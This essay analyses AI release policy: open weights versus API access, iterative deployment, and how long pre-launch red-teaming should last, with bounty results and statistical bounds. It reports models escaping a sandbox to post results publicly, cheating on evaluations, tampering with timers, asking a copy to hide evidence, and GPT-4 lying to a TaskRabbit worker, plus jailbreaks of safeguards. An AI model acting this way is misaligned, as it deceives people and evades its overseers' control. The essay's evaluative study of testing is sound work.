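Open weights offer benefits, most clearly for research, that an API cannot provide or provides only with the developer's permission. In its 2024 comment to the American government, OpenAI acknowledged that published weights had helped academics study the internals of AI models. Shevlane suggests that developers could run researchers' analysis software on the private model and return the results, or give trusted researchers deeper access. Both arrangements would recover some of the benefit. But unless someone else sets the terms, the developer chooses who may study its model and can refuse a project that might embarrass it.

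Publishing the weights also has a privacy advantage, because the monitoring that helps an API provider catch criminals also covers its honest customers. Anthropic, for example, keeps business customers' traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Shevlane thinks providers could monitor use while preserving privacy, but leaves open how.

Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. Solaiman warns that large developers, mostly in Western countries, gain influence over the direction of the field and may impose their cultural values on users elsewhere. Developers can also choose whom to serve, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's figures for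 2024, which show nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the platform, about twice as many as the year before, and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub linked that surge only indirectly to open AI tools, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

Shevlane doubts that spreading a technology widely also spreads power. Publishing the weights gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it, and people who are already powerful may benefit most. For example, an employer can use AI to surveil its workers, who cannot do the same in return. An API provider, however, can refuse to serve a government that wants to use AI for repression.

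According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic refused in 2026 to give the US Department of War full access to Claude because the proposed terms allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Control over access let Anthropic restrain a powerful customer, but it also left a private company to decide what a government department could do with the technology. Developers of open-weight models can write similar limits into their licences but have little power to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

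The choice between an API and open weights therefore depends largely on how dangerous the model is. In 2024 OpenAI supported both kinds of release. It argued that developers should assess the most expensive models for catastrophic risks before releasing them either way, and that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways attackers might retrain it. It proposed exempting cheaper models because they appeared much less likely to pose such risks and the cost of assessment could discourage small developers.

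## What is the case for giving many people access early?

Developers who favour early, wide access call their approach iterative deployment. They put a model into use, study what happens, and apply the lessons to the next model and its safeguards. Defenders of this approach argue that real use reveals harms that laboratory tests miss, that society adapts better to small steps than to one large one, that delay withholds benefits, and that restricted access concentrates power. These four claims are independent, and some of the evidence for them supports access for a few people better than access for everyone.

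### Learning from real use

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learnt from nearly two years of running its API. OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had also expected people to write malware with Codex, its code-writing model. It designed its rules and detection system around such risks.

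OpenAI did catch hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes. Some sent spam promoting dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it studied longer outputs in a pilot, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk. Testing the model alone would probably not have corrected this mistake, because the mistake was about how people would use the model.

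Existing safety tests were also a poor guide. Some measured only one narrow problem, such as bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions although customers wanted the model to write. OpenAI built its own classifiers for content such as hate speech and used them to filter the training data of later models.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, which did not report how common each kind of misuse was. Spam is repetitive and so easier to spot than an influence operation, whose operators try to look like ordinary customers. The misuse OpenAI found may therefore differ from the misuse it feared partly because some kinds were easier to detect.

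The main objection is that developers learn from misuse that harms other people. OpenAI admitted that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. The people who received the medical spam had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and most were probably not OpenAI's customers.

Flaws found only after release can do much more harm in medicine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The example supports the claim that laboratory tests miss problems, but here those problems put patients at risk.

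Defenders of iterative deployment reply that a developer can start with a small trial, where a problem that would appear anyway harms fewer people. Both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, began as private betas.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it, which existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

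The trial shows that good tests can miss important behaviour, but not that the public needed access, because a small group of monitored insiders found the problem. A small group can reveal a lot about how a model behaves, but OpenAI's employees would have been much less likely to discover the trade in medical spam, because the variety of misuse appears only when many people with their own aims can use the model.

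### Small steps and sudden jumps

The argument from adaptation is that early access helps society, as well as the developer, learn about AI. Its best-known statement is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argues that a gradual transition to AGI would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It adds that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so releasing less powerful versions and correcting mistakes is safer than having only one chance to get things right.

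OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases this argument on how the company now expects AGI to arrive, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AGI instead arrived in a sudden leap, earlier models would teach developers little about it, and developers could only practise by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI said it had taken this more cautious approach with GPT-2.

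Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this account, arguing that GPT-2's gradual release had already followed the philosophy of iterative development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI's pauses between releasing the model's four sizes support his argument.

In Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to AGI safety, Shah and colleagues also rely on gradual progress. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump far while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They warn that progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI may speed up research.

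Dangerous uses of a technology can arrive suddenly even when the technology improves smoothly. Suppose an attack on a computer network has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will complete the whole attack about 11% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it will complete the attack about 60% of the time.

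OpenAI reported a sudden change of this kind in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, has "High" and "Critical" levels for cybersecurity, and earlier models had reached only High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of test results it could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

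A defender can reply that the tests worked, because OpenAI recognised the jump before launch and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The developer can also reduce the jump for the public by limiting who gets the model or what it may do. But these are reasons to stage the release of such a model, not to offer it to everyone early.

Adaptation also depends on the time between steps. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If a new version arrives every two months and a hospital needs a year to change its procedures, the hospital has to adapt to six versions at once, even if each step is small.

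By November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, as quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. Under this proposal, people would still adapt in steps, but it no longer assumes that the steps will be small enough without such limits.

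### What delay costs

Every week that a developer holds back a useful model, people go without its help. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), compare AI to the electricity that reached rural America in the 1920s. Electricity first provided light and pumped water, but its deeper effects came from what people invented once they had it. They expect the same of AI, which can already help someone understand a medical bill or start a small business.

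OpenAI's evidence from its early API customers was more modest. In 2022 it reported massive productivity gains in individual tasks such as copywriting and summarising, which sometimes led to people losing their jobs and sometimes created new ones. The API also made some new work possible, such as analysing large collections of written feedback. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not understand the net effect well.

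The benefits of a model often depend on more than access to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A month's delay in releasing a model might have little effect on when patients receive a new drug. In software the benefit can come much sooner, because a maintainer can repair a flaw on the day a model finds it.

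Delay may therefore do the most harm in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants defenders to find and repair weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. That is a good reason to give defenders access early, but releasing the same abilities to everyone would also give them to attackers and could end the defenders' advantage. However, a restricted programme may leave out volunteer programmers and small organisations that also have systems to defend.

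Delay can be justified when the harm it might prevent is permanent. As a rough rule, waiting another week is worthwhile if the probability that the extra week's work would prevent the harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the benefit lost by waiting. If a week's delay means losing $10 million in benefits and the possible harm is $100 billion, waiting is worthwhile when that probability is above one in 10,000.

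When a developer can stop and repair a harm quickly, *H* is small, and the case for release is much stronger. Further testing also tends to find less over time, so *p* falls and the case for waiting weakens. Before release, though, nobody knows these numbers well. *B* should also include attacks that defenders could have prevented with the model, some of which would do permanent damage.

The long-running model that OpenAI tested internally caused a minor leak that the company could not undo. OpenAI had told it to post its results from a public programming contest only to an internal chat, but the model also found the contest's own instructions to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the new method and used it in their entries. The leaked information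 was harmless this time.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and promised to change its plans significantly if it did. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company that profits from deployment has a reason to decide that caution is not yet needed.

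According to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI halted the rollout of an advanced model on 28 September 2026. The next day it announced a new line of agents that work continuously. The halt counts against the most cynical reading of OpenAI's promise, that it would never stop a release, although OpenAI still decided for itself when the danger was great enough.

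### Spreading power without speeding up a race

A developer's own staff have a new model before anyone else. If the developer shares it only with a few large customers, those customers may gain an advantage over everyone without access. OpenAI argued in 2023 that wide access would decentralise power and bring more people with new ideas into research. Altman and Pachocki went further, writing that a good future cannot be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability.

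However, customers with access to a hosted model do not control it and still depend on its developer. Publishing the weights removes that dependence but may create others. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, argues in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach for most people because the data, computing power and expertise they need are concentrated elsewhere.

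Access to a model can help people even if they don't control it. A small firm that can rent the same model as a large competitor has a better chance of competing than one that can't. The small firm's access would be more secure if several companies offered similar models, because no single company could then cut it off. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

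Competition can also make developers less careful, because a company that fears losing customers to a rival's new model may shorten its own tests. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. Its updated framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attaches conditions to this, including publicly acknowledging the change, but its requirements still depend partly on what its rivals do.

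Users face competitive pressure too, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that this pressure can erode human control. A firm that insists on reviewing its AI's decisions may lose to one that lets the AI act at once. Giving everyone a capable model would spread power at first, but it could also give each person a strong reason to hand decisions over to the model.

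Anthropic has tried to slow down while continuing to compete. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

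Amodei nevertheless opposes a complete stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably also require an international agreement.

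Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If the critical period lasted six generations of models, as he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

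The 14-day rule restricts Anthropic's use of its own model but not customers' use. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to build the next one faster. Limiting public access may therefore remove some commercial pressure while doing little to slow the race inside the laboratories. It would also widen the gap in capabilities between developers and everyone else.

### Preparing for models that will spread anyway

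Some researchers think the debate focuses too much on controlling models and too little on preparing society for them. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when dangerous abilities have spread. They see alignment as only one of many defences.

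Altman and Pachocki define resilience as society's ability to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and quickly recover from disruptions caused by AI. They compare it to the seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safe enough for widespread use. For example, a hospital with working backups can recover from an attack that locks its files, whichever AI model the attacker used.

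*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* explains why model safeguards are not enough. They are not mandatory everywhere, some developers leave them out to preserve quality, and attackers can remove or bypass others cheaply. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI abilities people can get from measures that help society cope with them. It argues that society should build its capacity to adapt through a repeated three-step cycle.

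Early access can help build resilience, because a bank is more likely to improve its fraud checks after it has seen what AI-assisted fraud looks like. But the need for resilience can also be a reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can buy valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Altman and Pachocki want the world to be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep up.

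The comparison with cars also shows where this approach is weakest. Each crash harmed a limited number of people, and societies learnt to make cars safer over decades, after many deaths, by counting crashes, changing the rules and seeing whether deaths fell. An engineered epidemic would not allow such a long series of corrections, so preparations such as vaccine research and screening DNA orders have to happen before the first case.

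### When learning by release makes sense

Releasing a model to learn from it makes the most sense when the likely harms are visible, limited and reversible. A harm is visible if someone will notice it and connect it to the model soon enough to act. Spam sent through an API can be visible in this sense, but propaganda written with a downloaded model often won't be.

Harm is limited if the worst plausible outcome during the trial is small. That outcome depends only partly on the number of users, because one person with a sufficiently dangerous answer could harm thousands. Bystanders need protection too, because they cannot avoid the risk by choosing not to use the model.

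How reversible a release is depends on the harm it causes as well as on its form. A programmer can often restore files that an agent has deleted, but nobody can take back private data that a hacker has copied.

By these standards, the early API was a reasonable place to learn about spam and offensive role-play, provided that OpenAI acted quickly on what it saw. The case for early access is much weaker for a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself, because some of its attacks would go unnoticed and some of the damage would be permanent. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping logs, starting with few users and restricting the model's tools, but these measures don't help much if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

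OpenAI allowed for such cases in 2025. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or keep it private and release tools and technologies it had developed. For example, a company could publish the software fixes a dangerous model had written, so that everyone would benefit from them without being able to use the model for an attack.

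## What can a red-teaming period establish, and how long should it last?

Before a launch, developers measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, attack the safeguards to see whether they hold, and check how the model behaves on ordinary work. Only the attacks are strictly red-teaming, but people use the term loosely for all three. Good results on one kind of test are weak evidence about the others. For example, a model whose safeguards resist every attack may still delete a customer's files during ordinary work.

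### What each kind of test can show

Developers test dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off because refusals would hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. In a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defences removed, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable generally available model, did so in 8.8%.

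A success like this shows that the model has the ability, at least under test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos 5 on simulated company networks and noted that it would probably have done better if allowed to process more text. But the networks had no staff defending them, so the results could also overstate what the model would achieve against a well-defended company.

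Testers sometimes cannot produce a reliable score. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

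Attacks on safeguards can likewise prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. A failed attack is also uninformative if the model is too weak to do the forbidden task. Anthropic therefore chose tasks for its Fable 5 tests that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards.

Tests of conduct check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. The Decoder reported that METR caught OpenAI's o3 gaming its tests in about 1–2% of cases. In one case, o3 tampered with the clock that timed its program. Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A large sample of realistic work is good for finding common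 faults but may miss those that appear only in unusual situations. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

More time would not necessarily solve this last problem. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learnt to evade the monitoring. It concluded that a traditional evaluation before launch cannot determine whether a model behaves better or has learnt to avoid detection, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

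### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes the work in between. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Over several rounds, they tested an early version with few safety measures, then versions with new safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choice of testers had probably influenced which risks they looked for.

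The weapons experts found that GPT-4 could save a user several hours of research by gathering information that was public but hard to find. But its answers were often too vague, impractical or wrong to use, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The security experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It could also draft realistic phishing emails if given background on the target.

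Another tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases, a web search and a purchasing tool, which it used to find commercially available alternatives to a leukaemia drug. When the tester ordered one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. Although the drug was a harmless stand-in, the same steps might have worked for a dangerous compound, and testing the model alone would not have revealed this risk.

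OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model, and some of the training examples were prompts the experts had written. A classifier built from GPT-4 graded the model's answers against written rules, and OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones that looked similar. The launch version responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29% more often.

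These figures compare two different models, so they reflect every improvement between them and cannot show how much red-teaming contributed. OpenAI described the safeguards as brittle in some cases and said jailbreaks remained a problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources on its own. ARC gave the model a simple program that let it run commands and delegate work to copies of itself. During one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

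ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating by themselves. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version. That version could process longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. OpenAI accepted that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge these abilities reliably, but released GPT-4 without that test.

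OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4. One of its reasons for taking that time was a concern that the launch would speed up a race between developers, so the six months were not simply an estimate of how long testers needed. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. A delay can therefore be useful even after testing is finished, though that is a separate argument from the one for testing.

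### From months to days?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, relayed the concern that the company was racing ahead without proper safeguards.

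The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks, such as those relevant to biological weapons, to see how capable they could become, but had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. It also let people test checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in development, and then released a later version.

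Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning.

The contrast between GPT-4's six months and o3's few days is partly misleading. The six months covered OpenAI's whole safety programme, while the few days were how long particular testers had with o3. OpenAI did not disclose how long any one outside expert had with GPT-4. Testing times also did not fall steadily. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected disclosed access times with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. By this count, METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 but about three weeks with o3.

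Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that its o3 evaluation was relatively short and that more effort would probably have drawn out higher performance. However, according to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant to suggest that it had less time to test o3 than o1.

Disclosed times for 2025 and 2026 range from a few days to four weeks:

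| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
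| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | A few hours, then about 2 more days, before its interim findings |

Many developers disclose no times at all, so the table may not be typical. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. Of the windows in the table, only GPT-5's was about that long, and even then METR did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint just a week before release.

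OpenAI's point about automation has some merit. A developer can rerun thousands of standard prompts overnight, and OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier periods this way for Astra. But automation helps most with problems that somebody already knows how to test for. Apollo Research, for example, which studies deception and other misconduct by AI models, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch. It expected that developing suitable experiments would take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment, according to miclchen.

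### The attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, a competition that pays outsiders for finding flaws, had found no universal jailbreak. Details in the system card make this result less impressive than it sounds.

Most of those hours were spent attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, in a public competition run by Anthropic and the security company GraySwan. Its safeguards were similar to Fable 5's, with the same classifier, but the probe, a detector that uses a model's internal activity, had to be trained separately for each model. By 5 June the competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took on the order of 1,000 hours. Two succeeded, both on individual tasks that were among the simpler ones and had more legitimate uses.

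A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none was a successful jailbreak of any kind. Participants in the competitions could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, though a real attacker might do both.

Anthropic partly made up for this with its own automated attacker, which could go back and start again. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each with its normal safeguards. Anthropic did not regard the 5% as a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual use.

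Specialist firms had mixed results, mostly in tests of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not complete any of its tasks. Trajectory Labs used a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards to get the model to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. Adapting the method to the launch version took five days. The firm spent roughly another five days looking for a universal jailbreak with a different method and did not find one.

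AISI made the most worrying progress. Within a few hours of testing the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not to complete long tasks reliably. It was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

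AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a compressed testing window. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the time it took was not a fair way to compare Fable 5 with other models. The tests still give good evidence that casual attackers would struggle. They give much less assurance that a skilled team with another week would, and outsiders reported a jailbreak after the launch.

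### What 1,000 clean hours can rule out

Suppose that testers attack a safeguard for *n* hours and never succeed, and that each hour is an independent trial with the same chance of success, *p*. The probability of no success in *n* hours is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The highest success rate still reasonably compatible with this result is the value of *p* at which the result has a 5% probability. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the success rate the rule of three.

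If red-teamers work for 1,000 hours without a successful attack, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3% per hour. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 hours without a success would happen less than 5% of the time. But a model available to the public could easily draw 100 attackers working 100 hours each, and at 0.3% per hour they would expect 30 successes in total. They would have an even chance of at least one success within about 230 hours of combined work.

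Thirty is an upper limit, not a forecast, because the same clean run is also compatible with a true rate of zero. Lowering the limit to one success in 10,000 attacker-hours would take 30,000 clean hours, which is about 15 years of full-time work for one person or seven and a half weeks for a hundred people. The number of weeks therefore means little unless readers also know how many testers there were and what access they had.

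The bound also depends on which model the testers attacked. At the public competition's rate of about 100 attempts an hour, the 2,000 private submissions against Fable 5 amount to only about 20 hours of testing, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 14% per hour. The evidence from Opus 4.8 helps to the extent that the two models' safeguards are alike, which can't be determined from this calculation.

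Even the 0.3% figure is optimistic, because attackers learn from failed attempts and their chance of success can rise with each hour. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its method, and a thousand people who each gave up after an hour might never have managed it. Their thousand hours without a success would be poor evidence about whether one expert could succeed in six months.

Testers' skill matters for the same reason. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An average over all testers' hours would hide the difference between AISI's experts and amateurs.

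Attackers also share what they find. One person who discovers a universal jailbreak can publish it for thousands of others to use without any skill. The first discovery may cause most of the harm, so the probability of at least one discovery matters more than the expected total of 30.

Developers can close real attackers' accounts, whereas they usually let invited testers keep trying. They may also notice an attack and fix the flaw before many people exploit it. These defences can reduce the harm from a jailbreak, but 1,000 hours of red-teaming without a jailbreak does not measure how well they work.

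### A fixed period or a stopping rule?

The simplest rule is a fixed period, such as four weeks. Testers can plan around it, and the developer's staff cannot easily shorten it when a rival announces a new model. But four weeks may be too long for a small update and far too short for a model with a new kind of ability. Testers also get less than the full four weeks if they receive the model late or spend the first week getting their software to work with it.

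A developer could instead keep testing until testers stop finding new flaws. If they found twelve serious flaws in the first week, five in the second and none in the third, the same people using the same methods would probably find little in a fourth. New testers with other methods might still find plenty. Testers may also stop finding flaws because they lose interest. Anthropic turned its private competition for Fable 5 into hourly paid work partly to keep participants engaged, because the challenge was so hard.

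Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives a better estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight findings are also 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, so about six remain. This method usually underestimates the total, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone.

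The third option is to set a target and test until the model meets it. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is more useful than a date because it specifies what the safeguards should achieve, but it leaves open how many days are enough and whether a partial jailbreak counts as a failure. AISI got the model to answer single questions within hours and to complete parts of longer tasks within about two days. A strict reader could say that the safeguards fell short, while a lenient one could say that they held because AISI had no reliable way to complete a long task.

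In August 2026, OpenAI used a condition instead of a date to decide when to proceed with a stage of training. It said at the time that it was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold while it used smaller experiments to assess the model's behaviour and the safeguards. A developer could time a launch the same way, but it would still have to decide what counts as success.

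Safeguards can also meet a target by luck, and repeated testing makes this more likely. Suppose the target is 100 hours without a successful attack, and red-teamers have a 1% chance of success each hour. The safeguards have about a 37% chance of passing any given round. If the developer makes an ineffective fix after each failure, the chance of passing at least one of three rounds is about 75%. Reporting only the passing round would make the safeguards look much better than they are. Developers should therefore publish the failed rounds too and set the length of the final round in advance.

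If a developer fixes the flaws that red-teamers find, the released system differs from the one they tested. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI, whose attacks had been the most successful, could not properly test that version. The fix may well have worked, but Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety.

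The best rule probably combines a minimum period, which gives outsiders time to design tests, with a target, which stops the developer from launching just because the period has ended. If the developer significantly changes the model or its safeguards, the testers who broke the affected parts should test them again. Testing under this rule could take more than four weeks for a model like Mythos 5 and less for a minor update.

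### Testing after launch

Some testing can continue after release. Anthropic kept its bug bounties running and promised to update its defences quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak, and AISI continued its work on Fable 5. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it launched a bounty for universal jailbreaks of the model's biology safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI monitored all external use involving tools and checked for signs of misaligned behaviour, which covered real tasks rather than simulated ones.

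Later testing can also find problems that did not exist at launch. GPT-4's revised system card credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with publicly identifying an inconsistency in the model's refusals when it worked with the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI released the image generator months after GPT-4, so testing before GPT-4's launch in March 2023 could not have covered the combination.

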